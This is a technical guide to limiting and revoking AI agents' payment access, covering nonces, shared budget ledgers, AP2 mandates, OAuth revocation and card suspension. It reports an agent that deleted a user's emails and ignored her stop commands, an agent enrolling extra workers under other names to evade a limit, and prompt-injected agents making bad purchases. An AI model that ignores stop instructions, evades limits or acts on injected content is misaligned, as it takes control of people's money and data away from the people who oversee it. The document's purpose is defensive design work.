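| With the request details | No | Yes |
| With the nonce | Yes | No |
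| With both | Yes | Yes |

The nonce doesn't stop a redirected mandate, because the attacker may be the first to use that mandate. When the verifier checked both the nonce and the request details, it stopped all of the attacks and refused no legitimate requests, while the version with neither check stopped none. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Checking the signature took roughly 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce registry 1.0 and the request details 0.2.

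The perfect score follows almost directly from the design, since a program that correctly refuses every repeated nonce will stop every repeat. Without that check, it will stop none. Lan and colleagues give much the same explanation, adding that the storage must always return an up-to-date answer. The 0% also understates how well a full AP2 verifier would do, because AP2 requires a merchant to check that a mandate matches its latest order. The useful findings are that the two checks stop different attacks and that together they add little more than a millisecond.

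The memory figures are less informative. The registry peaked at about 12 MB, even with a 300-second window, but that test lasted only ten seconds. At 10,000 transactions a second, it could have stored at most 100,000 nonces, or about 120 bytes for each. At that rate, a full 60-second window would need around 72 MB, and a 30-minute window, which would suit the invoice agent's credential, around 2.2 GB. A large payment company could provide that much memory, and the firm would have only three identifiers to store. The verifier needs to keep each identifier for as long as it might accept the mandate, plus an allowance for clock differences. Otherwise, a copied mandate could work again after the verifier has deleted the record.

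The verifier records the nonce before it forwards the request, so if the connection to the merchant then fails, the verifier will refuse a retry even though no payment took place. The agent also can't tell from the refusal whether the first attempt succeeded. For invoices, it would be better to store the outcome beside the identifier and return it when the agent tries again.

### Counting spending in one ledger

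Each purchase has its own identifier, so accepting each identifier only once doesn't stop two purchases from exceeding a shared budget. Suppose the firm sets aside €1,000 for office supplies and gives two sub-agents a limit of €700 each. If one spends €700 on a printer and the other spends €700 on chairs, both stay within their limits, but the firm has spent €1,400.

The firm could give each sub-agent €500 instead. This is safe and requires no communication between the verifiers, but then neither sub-agent can buy a €700 printer, even when the whole €1,000 is unspent. A shared *ledger*, meaning one record of everything spent under the budget, avoids this waste. It has to be up to date at the moment of each decision, and a verifier that checks the total first and updates it afterwards can still fail:

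| Step | What the verifier does | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total for the printer request | €0 |
| 2 | Reads the total for the chairs request | €0 |
| 3 | Accepts the printer, since €700 is within the budget | €700 |
| 4 | Accepts the chairs, using the total it read in step 2 | €1,400 |

Bounded Agents, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time. A developer who runs several copies of a verifier to handle more traffic can easily break that assumption without noticing.

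The standard solution is to reserve the money before paying. Let *T* be the budget, *S* the amount spent and *R* the amount reserved for payments in progress. The verifier accepts a request for an amount *a* only if

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *T*,

and adds *a* to *R* in the same indivisible step. When the payment succeeds, the verifier subtracts *a* from *R* and adds the actual cost to *S*. If the payment definitely fails, it only subtracts *a* from *R*. Since *S* + *R* rises only when the verifier accepts a request, it can't exceed *T*, provided that no payment costs more than the amount reserved for it.

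| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €0 | €0 | €1,000 |
| Verifier accepts €700 for the printer | €0 | €700 | €300 |
| Verifier refuses €700 for the chairs | €0 | €700 | €300 |
| The printer costs €640 after a discount | €640 | €0 | €360 |
| Verifier accepts €350 for cheaper chairs | €640 | €350 | €10 |

If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the shop has charged for the printer, the €700 should stay reserved until the shop or the bank confirms the result. Releasing it after a few minutes would let the other sub-agent spend money that may already be gone. Keeping it reserved may delay the chairs until Monday, but that is usually a smaller problem than overspending.

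Scheduled payments also need to count toward an agent's spending limits. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes an interface that reports the money an agent has spent, the money earmarked for payments that aren't yet due, and the remainder. Spent and earmarked money both count against a limit for each payee and a limit for the agent as a whole, and a payment must stay within both limits. Dakota advises checking the remainder before scheduling a payment, because otherwise a payment that exceeds it is refused only on the due date, perhaps days later, and the payee goes unpaid. But two agents could check at the same moment and each find enough money for its own payment, even if there isn't enough for both. Reserving the money when scheduling a payment would prevent this.

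The ledger must also cover every route to the money. If an AP2 mandate with a $1,000 budget lists cards from two wallets, and each wallet counts only the payments it has approved, the agent could spend $2,000. Coinbase's limits on trades don't cover payments for data, which have their own limits. The firm can either send all payments through one broker that keeps the ledger, or divide the budget between the routes in advance. If the firm uses a broker, an outage should stop new payments, because a verifier can't check how much of the budget is left without reading the ledger.

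The limit may also change between approval and payment. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue. The system approved the order under version 41 of the agent's limits, but a lower limit takes effect as version 42 before a program sends the order to the broker. A check just before submission finds the old version number and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, which provides evidence that the software behaves as intended but not that it reduces losses in a real market.

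### Purpose and wrongful refusals

Enforcement can't establish whether a payment serves the principal's purpose. Suppose an attacker sends the office-supplies agent a false stock report, and it buys €640 of toner that nobody needs from an approved shop. The signature, payee, amount and budget all pass the checks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate in this way. The limits still keep the loss below €1,000, and limiting the loss is all AP2 claims its constraints do when prompt injection leads to a bad purchase.

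Adding "buy only what the office needs" to the mandate wouldn't help because, as Shajari observes, writing down a requirement doesn't guarantee protection if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it. The firm could instead require a purchase order number from its accounting records, which a verifier can check. Whoever creates purchase orders would then decide what the office needs, so the agent mustn't be able to create them.

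The other objection is that enforced limits block legitimate work. A person would probably pay a €1,020 bill for necessary supplies despite a €1,000 guideline, but a verifier will refuse the payment. Suppose this happens three times a month and each refusal costs €20 of the bookkeeper's time. Raising the monthly budget to €1,500 would save €60 a month and put another €500 at risk. That is worthwhile if the chance of losing the extra €500 in any month is below 12%. Removing the budget would put about €59,000 more at risk for the same saving, so the chance of losing it would have to be below roughly 0.1%.

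A busy firm may still remove the budget if refusals are frequent. An error message that names the limit and the amount remaining, as Coinbase's does, helps by showing the bookkeeper that the bill is only €20 over. She can then approve a separate mandate for that one bill and leave the €1,000 budget unchanged.

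## Revoking access when the task ends

Once the agent has paid the three invoices, the firm has no reason to let it keep its payment access. *Revocation* means withdrawing access before it expires, by changing what verifiers accept. People often skip this step because telling the agent to stop, or closing the program, seems to have the same effect.

An agent may keep acting after its user tells it to stop. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails in her crowded inbox to delete or archive. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's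 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". Yue's explanation, as recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens older text to fit what the model can read.

This is one person's account, and it concerns email, but she saw it happen and knows the field. Killing the processes stopped the agent because it ran on a single machine she could reach. That alone wouldn't have revoked the agent's access to her mailbox, so a restarted agent could have kept deleting emails.

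A stop message can fail in several ways when an agent handles payments. The agent's credential stays valid, and copies of it may exist in a log or on another machine. Sub-agents may never get the message, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes the plan. Payments the agent has already scheduled will still leave the account even if it is no longer running. Because the message is only an instruction to a language model, an email claiming that the bookkeeper has lifted the hold might also restart payments she had stopped.

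The firm should still send the message, since it often works and may prevent a bad payment in the seconds before revocation takes effect.

### How a system knows the task has ended

The agent's report that it has finished a task is a poor trigger for revoking access. An agent misled by an attacker may report that it still has work to do, and a crashed agent won't report anything. But each way a task can end leaves evidence outside the agent's report.

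| Event | Evidence from outside the agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last payment made | The bank's confirmations, matched to the three invoices | The bank may accept a payment and return it later |
| Deadline | The verifier's clock | Some of the work may remain undone |
| Cancellation | The bookkeeper's entry in the firm's software, from a device the agent can't operate | She may forget to make it |
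| Failure | A refusal from the bank, or a crash report from the server running the agent | A brief outage can look like a failure |
| Silence | No request reaches the broker for a set time | Some tasks involve long waits |

Whether an agent's inactivity signals a problem depends on its task. Twenty minutes of inactivity in the middle of an invoice run suggests that something has gone wrong, but an agent that pays the monthly electricity bill is normally inactive for a month at a time.

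For purchases under AP2, the best evidence is the signed receipt, which contains a hash of the closed mandate that ties it to one purchase. The agent can't forge the receipt but can withhold it, so the firm should get the payment receipt from the Credential Provider, which AP2 sends it to as well as to the agent. AP2 otherwise relies on the agent to narrow or retire an open mandate after a successful purchase.

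What the receipt counts also matters. *ActWithin* (2026), a proposal for limiting wrong payments in batches, counts settled payments, while AP2 counts approvals and presentations of mandates. If the bank accepts all three of the firm's payments on Friday but returns the €900 payment on Monday because the supplier has closed its account, only two suppliers have their money, even though all three payments were approved.

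*ADF-EA* (2026), a system for checking what agents have accomplished, counts a task as complete only when every goal has supporting evidence, no obligation is outstanding, and nothing still in progress can undo the result. Stopping the agent doesn't satisfy this test. The test is sensible for telling the bookkeeper that the suppliers have been paid, but bad for deciding when to revoke access. A firm that waited for it would leave the agent able to make payments all weekend while the €900 cleared.

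Any event in the table should therefore end the agent's power to pay. The firm can check afterwards whether the job was done, and the agent can keep its permission to look up payment statuses in the meantime. If the €900 comes back on Monday, the bookkeeper can issue a new mandate with the right account number.

### How revocation reaches the verifier

The oldest of the useful mechanisms is *revocable forwarding*, which David Redell described in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The owner of a resource gives a program access to an intermediary that forwards requests, rather than to the resource itself, and can turn the intermediary off. Every copy of the program's reference leads to the same intermediary, so the owner can revoke them all without knowing how many exist or who has them.

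A credential broker works the same way. When the firm closes the mandate at the broker, the broker stops forwarding requests from the agent, its sub-agents and anyone who has stolen their credentials. This fails if the agent has ever obtained the bank's own token, because the agent can then send requests directly to the bank.

To cancel an OAuth token under *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), the firm's software identifies itself to the bank's authorisation server and sends the token. The server checks that it issued the token to that software, then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, the shorter-lived tokens used to make payments. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working, so the firm should send the refresh token first. This should also end the access tokens that came from it,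 if the server supports cancelling access tokens.

A sub-agent with its own identity and token needs its own revocation request, because the server will cancel a token only for the software it issued the token to. The server also returns a success code if it doesn't recognise the token, so a request with a mistyped token gets the same reply as one that worked.

Many tokens are signed documents that a verifier can check by itself, so cancelling one at the server has no effect on a verifier that never contacts the server. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, notes that a signature and an expiry date show that a credential is genuine and unexpired, but not whether it has since been revoked. A verifier can learn that only from a live check or a sufficiently recent signed status record.

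*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662) is the standard way to make a live check. The verifier sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies whether it is active. A verifier that stores and reuses the reply to save time may accept a token that has since been revoked. *Provable Authority* gives each piece of evidence its own maximum age, based partly on the risk, and requires the system to assess that age whenever someone initiates a payment. A bank could accept a five-minute-old reply for reading a balance but require a new one for a transfer.

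The server can also notify verifiers of a revocation, so they don't have to query it for every payment. OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines signed messages for this, including one reporting that a user's session has been revoked. But a verifier that misses the message will keep accepting the credential.

In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates, the principal or a supervisor signs a revocation that identifies the mandate, and the system sends it to the verifiers and records it in a log. To guard against missed messages, a verifier refuses requests when its revocation data is older than a set limit, so an attacker who blocks the messages can delay a revocation only until that limit is reached. An outage in the notification service also blocks legitimate payments, but that usually costs less than paying on a withdrawn mandate.

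Cancelling a card stops new purchases, but a merchant can usually still collect a payment the issuer has already authorised. Card networks also run services that pass replacement card details to merchants, so replacing a card may not end a subscription.

Deleting a signing key works only if the firm knows where every copy is. It also doesn't affect anything the agent has already signed, so a closed mandate signed at 13:05 can still work after the firm deletes the key at 13:06. Having the verifier reject the matching public key is more reliable because it blocks both old and new signatures.

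Removing a session key on a blockchain is a transaction, so it takes effect only when the network includes it in a block. Pending transactions are often public, so someone who controls the agent may see the removal and offer a higher fee to get a payment processed first. If the agent ever held an ordinary wallet's signing key, that key can't be revoked, and the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone else uses the key to take it.

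### Revocation in AP2

Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't define a way to revoke a mandate. The agent-authorization chapter gives verifiers three jobs: check the chain of signatures, check that the closed mandate repeats any fixed values in the open one, and evaluate the constraints. None of the four errors it defines means that the user has withdrawn the mandate.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of v0.2 by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Intuit, shows the same gap. Its account of the verification phase covers signatures, constraints, the link to the order, expiry and previous use, but not revocation. Version 0.2 was still the documented version on 20 November 2026, the date *ActWithin* gives for its description of the protocol.

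To give users control over long-lived mandates, AP2's implementation notes recommend that the Shopping Agent provide a way to manage active ones. The specification doesn't cover managing them on a separate Trusted Surface. This puts the control in the agent's own software, although AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Deleting a mandate there doesn't invalidate a copy, which will work for anyone who can still use the agent's key.

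The simplest thing a user can do about this today is set a short expiry, as AP2 recommends. Its sample open mandates last one hour. The expiry field is optional, so the user should make sure it is filled in.

The user can also revoke access through the Credential Provider. The agent needs a payment token for each card purchase, and a wallet can refuse to issue one if the user has removed the card or blocked the agent's key. When mandates overlap, AP2 also allows providers to invalidate tokens they have already issued. If the mandate lists cards from two wallets, the user has to contact both.

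A more ambitious option is to add revocation to the mandate. AP2 allows mandates to use any field from the underlying credential format, including an optional status field that can point to a list of withdrawn credentials. This would help only if the wallet and the merchant both agreed to check the list, so the user should ask them before relying on it.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an agent buys market data for €50 every 10 seconds, using a 15-minute token. The verifiers check the token's signature and expiry but not whether the firm has revoked it. If the firm revokes the token just after the server issues it, the agent can still make 90 payments, worth €4,500, before the token expires. If the firm revokes it at a random point in its life, the agent can still spend €2,250 on average.

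More generally, let *a* be the amount of each payment, *i* the seconds between payments, *d* the delay before verifiers stop accepting the token, and *b* the unspent budget. Give or take one payment,

loss = min(*b*, *a* × *d* ÷ *i*).

| How verifiers learn of the revocation | Longest delay | Payments | Loss without a budget | Loss with €500 of budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They check before every payment | None | 0 | €0 | €0 |
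| They reuse a status reply for one minute | 60 seconds | 6 | €300 | €300 |
| They reuse a status reply for five minutes | 300 seconds | 30 | €1,500 | €500 |
| They wait for the token to expire | 900 seconds | 90 | €4,500 | €500 |

The firm can also use the formula to set the maximum age of a status reply. If it is willing to lose €100 after revoking, verifiers may reuse a reply for at most 100 × 10 ÷ 50 = 20 seconds.

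These figures start when the firm revokes the token, but the firm may take much longer to notice a problem. If nobody notices for two hours and the broker keeps renewing the token, the agent can make 720 payments totalling €36,000 before the firm acts. A faster status check wouldn't prevent those payments, but a €500 budget would limit the whole loss to €500, so quick revocation is not a substitute for a budget.

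A verifier that enforces a budget already reads the ledger before each payment, so the firm can record revocations there too. To revoke the agent's access, the firm lowers the budget to the total already spent or reserved, in one indivisible step. This blocks new payments but lets those already reserved finish. Because the system looks up the budget for every payment, it doesn't need to wait 15 minutes for a revocation to take effect.

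### The order of work

The bookkeeper, or the software acting for her, should revoke access in this order.

1. **Block new payments.** Close the mandate in the ledger or at the broker, so that verifiers refuse anything new.
2. **Stop renewals.** Revoke the refresh token and remove the broker's permission to request more tokens for this mandate.
3. **Revoke derived credentials.** Get the list of sub-agents' tokens from the issuer's records, since the main agent may leave some out.
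4. **Cancel scheduled payments.** Include standing orders and anything waiting in the firm's own software.
5. **List the payments in flight.** Compare the broker's record with the bank's.
6. **Send a test request that must fail.** Repeat it with each credential that used to work.

If the firm cancels scheduled payments first, the agent can schedule more. If it cancels the current token before stopping renewals, the agent's software may obtain another. Once the firm has blocked new payments, the list of pending payments can only get shorter.

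If a theft is under way, the firm should also call the bank at once and ask it to block the account, because the timing of that notice can affect who bears the loss.

Revoking derived credentials is harder when several agents share a helper. VERA, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, records who has delegated to whom and revokes individual links. Suppose the invoice agent and the payroll agent both use a helper that converts currencies. If the firm revokes the invoice agent's link, the helper can still work for payroll, because the payroll agent authorised it separately. This avoids disrupting wages, but the firm has to check that the payroll link doesn't also let the helper pay suppliers.

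The program that submits queued payments needs to check the mandate's status just before submitting each one, as with the trading order in Shajari's example. This is faster and less error-prone than cancelling the payments one by one.

One test case in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) is a useful standard for the final test. An agent makes a request under a revoked permission, and the system must refuse it before sending anything out, reserve nothing, and record the refusal.

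The test request has to be one that would have succeeded before the revocation. If the agent has already paid invoice B-352, a second attempt would fail even without the revocation, because the mandate allows only one payment per invoice. The firm could add to the mandate a one-cent payment to its own savings account, reserved for this test. If the payment goes through, the revocation failed, but the firm has lost no money. If the verifier refuses it, the error should give revocation as the reason. The broker has to keep the old tokens until the test is over and should then delete them.

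### Payments already in flight

Blocking new payments doesn't recall money already on its way. The firm's options depend on how far each payment has got and on the rules of the bank or card network.

| Stage | What has happened | What the firm can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The agent has asked the broker, which has sent nothing to the bank | Refuse the request and release the reserved money |
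| Scheduled | The bank is holding the payment for a later date | Cancel it before the bank's cut-off, often the day before |
| Submitted | The bank has accepted the payment but hasn't settled it | Ask the bank to stop or recall it, or ask the merchant to cancel a card payment before collecting it |
| Settled | The payee has the money | Ask the payee for a refund, or dispute a card payment |

An instant bank transfer usually finishes before anyone can stop it, but a cryptocurrency transfer may stay pending for longer. While it is pending, the owner can sometimes replace it with another transfer that has the same sequence number and a higher fee. Once the network has confirmed the original, only the recipient can return the money.

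Suppose the firm revokes the agent's access at 13:07 on Friday. The €1,200 payment for the first invoice has settled. The €900 payment for the second has been sent to the bank, which hasn't confirmed it, and the agent has only requested the €2,100 payment for the third. The broker blocks the third payment and frees the €2,100 reserved for it, but keeps the €900 reserved until the bank confirms whether the second payment went through. The bookkeeper has until 17:00 to pay the third invoice herself.

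She shouldn't automatically recall the €900 payment. Because the mandate fixed the account number and the amount, the money is going to the right supplier even if an attacker has misled the agent, and a recall would only make it late. If the mandate had let the agent choose the payee, she should ask for a recall immediately and check the account number afterwards. Recalling a good payment would cause some embarrassment and delay the supplier's money, but a thief may empty the receiving account within minutes.

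Revoking an agent's access also doesn't cancel purchases it has already agreed to make. If the office-supplies agent ordered a €640 printer to be billed on delivery, the firm may still owe the money. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* includes a similar test case, in which a new agent replaces one whose permission has been revoked. The system must refuse the new agent's requests until someone grants it fresh authority, and it must keep the first agent's commitments on record throughout. For the printer, this means giving the bookkeeper a list of open orders as well as payments.

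### Resources the agent has acquired

An agent that can spend money can buy things that remain usable after its authorization ends. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, discuss computing power, credentials, accounts, services and other agents. In one of their examples, a provider refunds a purchase but doesn't cancel the credential that came with it, so the agent still has the access it bought.

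In another of their examples, the rules allow an agent one active worker program, but it enrols four under different names. A budget can't prevent this because the programs are free.

Suppose the office-supplies agent rents a cloud server for €20 a month to compare prices. The server keeps running after the firm revokes the agent's access to the bank. Cancelling the card doesn't cancel the contract, so the provider may keep billing the firm. The server might also hold copies of other credentials, or run a second agent that has opened accounts of its own.

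Zhu and Wang propose keeping whatever the agent acquires under a broker's control from the start.

1. The broker authorises the purchase and reserves any money it needs.
2. When the provider delivers, the broker puts the new resource in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
3. Software reads the provider's own records to find out what the resource can do.
4. The broker activates the resource only if its powers, combined with everything else the agent has acquired, are within the limits.
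5. The agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, which checks the current permissions at every use.

In their example, a $20 order for a read-only server arrives with an administrator's credential. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, so every payment check passes, and only the check in step 4 stops the agent from using the credential. The reference in step 5, a form of revocable forwarding, lets the firm cut off, in one place, the agent's access to everything it has acquired.

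In tests, the reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and their guarantees apply only if every acquisition goes through the broker. An agent with a web browser and an email address could open a free account without going through the broker, which is a good reason to withhold both unless the task needs them.

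The invoice mandate avoids the problem because it allows only single transfers to three suppliers. If a task needs a server, the firm should open the account in its own name, with an email address the agent can't read, and give the agent a limited key. When the task ends, someone has to revoke that key and any others created with it, stop the servers and sub-agents, save any data the firm needs, and close the account. The firm should remove the payment method last, because a failed payment doesn't necessarily shut anything down. A charge from the provider on the next month's statement may be the final bill, but another charge the month after means something is still running.

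## Suspending access or ending it for good

After a firm blocks its agent from making payments, it has to decide whether anyone can restore that access. People use "revoking" for four actions that differ on this point.

| Act | What changes | What still works | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The program stops running | Its credentials, for anyone who has a copy | Start the program again |
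| Suspend a credential | Verifiers refuse it for now | Other credentials for the same account | Lift the suspension |
| Destroy a credential | Verifiers refuse it permanently | Other credentials for the same account | Impossible; issue a new one |
| Close the account | Nobody can pay from it | Debts and contracts the agent has entered into | Usually impossible; open a new one |

Pausing is the weakest of these measures because it changes nothing at the verifier. Notion's *Disable or re-enable an agent in a space* describes how administrators of its office software can turn off an agent, so the events that normally start it no longer do. Notion also records why an agent is paused, such as using credits at a runaway rate, which helps an investigation.

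### What each provider can undo

Card issuers usually offer both a reversible and a permanent stop. According to Stripe's *Update a card*, an "inactive" card declines payments until the business that issued it reactivates it, while a "canceled" card is permanently stopped. Reactivation can fail if the cardholder has overdue requirements, so the business shouldn't rely on reactivating a card shortly before a deadline.

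Mastercard makes the same distinction for its tokens. It declines every payment on a suspended token, and a deleted one can never become active again. Several parties can suspend the same token at once, and each can normally lift only its own suspension. If the bank and the wallet company have both suspended the firm's token, it won't work until both lift their suspensions. With Apple Pay, however, the bank can also lift a suspension that the cardholder imposed.

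The options also depend on who makes the request. Visa lets card issuers suspend and resume tokens, but J.P. Morgan tells merchants that Visa doesn't let them suspend any. The rows on wallets and bank accounts in the table below describe the usual case.

| Access | Reversible stop | Permanent end | Coming back after a permanent end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Freeze it or make it inactive | Cancel it | Give a new card number to every merchant |
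| Card-network token | Suspend it | Delete it | Have the card tokenised again |
| Exchange connection or key (Coinbase) | Set the order limit to 0 | Revoke the connection or delete the key | Sign in and consent again, or create a new key |
| Wallet signing key | None | Move the money to another wallet | Give a new address to everyone who pays in |
| Bank account | Ask the bank to block payments | Close it | Open an account with a new number |

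Setting an order limit of zero at Coinbase pauses the agent's orders but, like any other order limit there, doesn't cover closing positions, conversions, transfers or data payments. If a user restores access by deleting the zero without entering another figure, the agent's orders are uncapped.

A stop can also cover more or less than the firm intended. Mastercard's *Change a Token Status* describes a system in which blocking a card changes the status of every token connected to it. That would stop the office-supplies agent, but also the phone bill payment if the firm makes it with the same card. KeyBank's *Update Token Status* describes an option that stops too little, because it removes a deleted token only from the customer's device or app, and subscriptions continue to charge it.

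Stripe's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to old cards when a business regains the ability to issue cards. One page says the old cards become active again, while the support article *Issuing* says they stay permanently disabled. A firm that wants to disable a card permanently should cancel the card itself and not rely on having closed the card-issuing service.

### Which act suits which event

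| Event | What to do at once | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Destroy the credential | Issue a new one for the next task |
| Unexplained behaviour | Suspend the credential, then pause the agent | Restore or destroy the credential by a set time |
| Leaked key | Destroy it, or move the money if it is a wallet key | Find the leak before issuing another |
| Disputed payment | Block further payments to that payee | Keep the card or account open until the dispute ends |
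| Agent retired | Destroy every credential it held | Close accounts opened only for it, after the last bills and refunds |

When a task is finished, the firm no longer has a reason to keep the credential. Suspending it also stops payments, but anyone allowed to lift the suspension can restore it without stating a new task, payee or budget. Suppose the firm creates a virtual card for one hotel booking and freezes it afterwards. Eight months later, somebody tidying up the card list reactivates it, and the hotel, which still has the number, can charge it again. If the firm had cancelled the card, someone making a new booking would have had to choose a merchant and an amount for a new one.

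Freezing access is more convenient than ending it, especially when a new card takes days to arrive. Replacing a token or a virtual card usually takes minutes, so convenience is a weaker reason to freeze one. A monthly electricity bill is different because the task isn't finished until the last payment, but each month's payment token should still expire after that month's payment.

A firm should suspend an agent's access when it can't yet explain the agent's behaviour. An agent that asks to pay an unfamiliar account may be following an attacker's instructions or may have misread a digit. Suspension stops the agent in either case and lets the firm decide later whether to end its access for good. Without a time limit, though, a suspended credential can stay in place indefinitely and could be switched back on. The firm could set the credential to end permanently after 24 hours unless someone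 restores it.

A firm should never reactivate a leaked key, because that would restore the thief's access along with the agent's. KeyBank's reason codes for token changes include "found" and "no fraud", which make sense for a lost phone that turns up. A key found in a public log is different, because nobody can tell how many people copied it. Even for a lost phone, the bank in the case in Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* deletes the tokens to avoid fraud. If suspending a key is quicker than destroying it, the firm should suspend it first and then destroy it.

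The right response to a disputed payment depends on what went wrong. If the firm doesn't recognise the payment, it should treat the credential as leaked. If the agent bought the right printer but the shop delivered a broken one, blocking that shop is enough, because the agent did nothing wrong and stopping all its purchases would hurt the firm. The firm should keep the account open because the refund may go there.

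Of these events, only an agent's retirement normally justifies closing an account, and then only if nobody else uses it. For example, the firm's current account stays open when the invoice agent is retired.

### Coinbase's automatic stop

An automatic suspension can take effect while the user is asleep. Coinbase's auto-stop control halts an agent's trading when the portfolio falls by more than a percentage the user chooses, which is 5% in The Paypers' example. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) quotes the company as saying that trading stays off "until you turn trading back on in the Coinbase app". The agent can't turn it back on, just as it can't change Coinbase's other limits.

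A $1,000 portfolio would trigger auto-stop once its value fell below $950. Auto-stop blocks new trades but doesn't sell what the portfolio already holds, so it protects much less against a bad position than against an agent that trades badly. If the portfolio is entirely in one currency that then falls by another 20%, the user has $760.

The user also needs to know which value the 5% is measured from. If the portfolio has grown from $1,000 to $1,200, the stop comes at $950 if Coinbase measures from the starting value and at $1,140 if it measures from the peak. If each restart sets a new starting value, losses can build up without any single one exceeding 5%. Five stops of 5% each would leave about 77% of the original $1,000 (0.95⁵), a loss of $226.

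A low threshold causes false alarms. Suppose a portfolio's daily changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. It will then fall by more than 5% on about 5% of days, or 17 days a year, whatever the agent does. A user who restarts trading that often will probably no longer check what caused each suspension.

A percentage loss is a poor trigger for the invoice agent because every correct payment lowers the balance. The trigger should instead be a request outside the agent's mandate. Bitnob's *Card Status Management* gives an example for cards, in which a $20 refund from a shop where the card has never been used automatically freezes the card.

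### What a permanent end can break

Refunds are the most common difficulty. Merchants can still refund a cancelled card, according to Emburse's *Canceled Cards*, which covers one provider of business cards. The retailer NVGTN can refund only the original payment method, according to its *Refunds to Deactivated or Closed Accounts*, and expects the bank to pass the money to a replacement card, hold it, or post a cheque. A retailer isn't the best authority on what banks do, so the firm should ask its card issuer before it cancels a card with a refund outstanding. Freezing the card may be safer in the meantime. Paused cards from the provider Slash can still receive refunds, according to Cardenas's *Card statuses*.

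Subscriptions fail because the seller's stored credential no longer works. J.P. Morgan tells merchants to remove deleted tokens from their stored cards and to tokenise the card again if the customer comes back. It recommends suspension when a customer puts a subscription on hold. A firm that uses agents can avoid most of these failures by giving each agent and each subscription its own card, so that ending one doesn't affect the others.

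Records usually survive, but perhaps not all of them. Mastercard's *Support* shows that banks can still read a deleted token's status history, comments and transactions, but the transaction list covers only the last 30 days. If the firm starts investigating in the sixth week, it will need its own records or the bank's. It should download these records and the agent's logs before closing an account.

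If the owner destroys the only copy of a wallet's key, nobody can move the money again. The owner should first send the money to a new wallet and confirm that it has arrived. Even then, it is better to keep the old key offline than to destroy it, because a late refund to the old address would be stranded without it. Wallets that separate the agent's access from the key avoid this problem. Circle offers one that never exposes any part of the key to the agent, so the owner can cut off the agent and keep the key.

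### The cost of one alarm

Lifting a suspension takes minutes, but a settled payment may be impossible to recover. Coinbase describes its settled data payments as irreversible, and the recipient of a bank transfer can refuse to return it. Zhou and Zhang point out that refunds, where they exist, can compensate for a wrong purchase but can't undo an unauthorised disclosure of information. This favours suspending access first, especially when the agent can still lose a lot.

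Suppose the invoice agent has paid the first supplier €1,200. At 13:05 on Friday it asks to pay an account that nobody recognises. The two remaining invoices total €3,000 and are due by 17:00. The firm can let the agent continue, suspend its credential and investigate, or destroy the credential and have the bookkeeper pay by hand. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show the method:

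- There is a 10% chance that an attacker controls the agent. He would take everything within reach, and the firm would recover none of it.
- Investigating costs €20 of the bookkeeper's time. Replacing and testing a credential costs €60.
- Paying late costs €100 in fees and apologies. The chance of it is 5% after a suspension and 20% after destroying the credential.
- If an attacker does control the agent, there is a 10% chance that the bookkeeper misses this and restores access.

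Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls the agent and *L* the amount he could still take. The expected costs are

continue: *pL*

suspend: 20 + 0.05 × 100 + *p*(0.1*L* + 0.9 × 60) = 25 + *p*(0.1*L* + 54)

destroy: 20 + 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 100.

| Limits on the agent | Most it can still lose | Continue | Suspend | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact payees and amounts | €0 | €0 | €30 | €100 |
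| €4,200 budget, any payee | €3,000 | €300 | €60 | €100 |
| None; the agent has the password | €58,800 | €5,880 | €618 | €100 |

When an agent has a budget but no limit on payees, suspending its access is cheapest if the chance of an attack is between about 1% and 21%. Below that range, the risk doesn't justify interrupting the agent's work, and above it, the firm should end the access at once. An unexplained request probably falls in the middle. A key found in a public log is near the top, which is why the decision table lists a different response for it.

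If the agent has the password, changing it to end access for good is cheaper than suspending access, because even a small chance of wrongly restoring access puts €58,800 at risk.

On the top row's figures, the firm should ignore the alarm only if the limits work perfectly. Suspension is worth its €30 cost if there is more than roughly a 0.6% chance that the verifier has a gap through which an attacker could reach the whole balance. Few firms could be more confident than that in software they had written themselves, so suspending is sensible here too, though it can wait until the bookkeeper has finished lunch.

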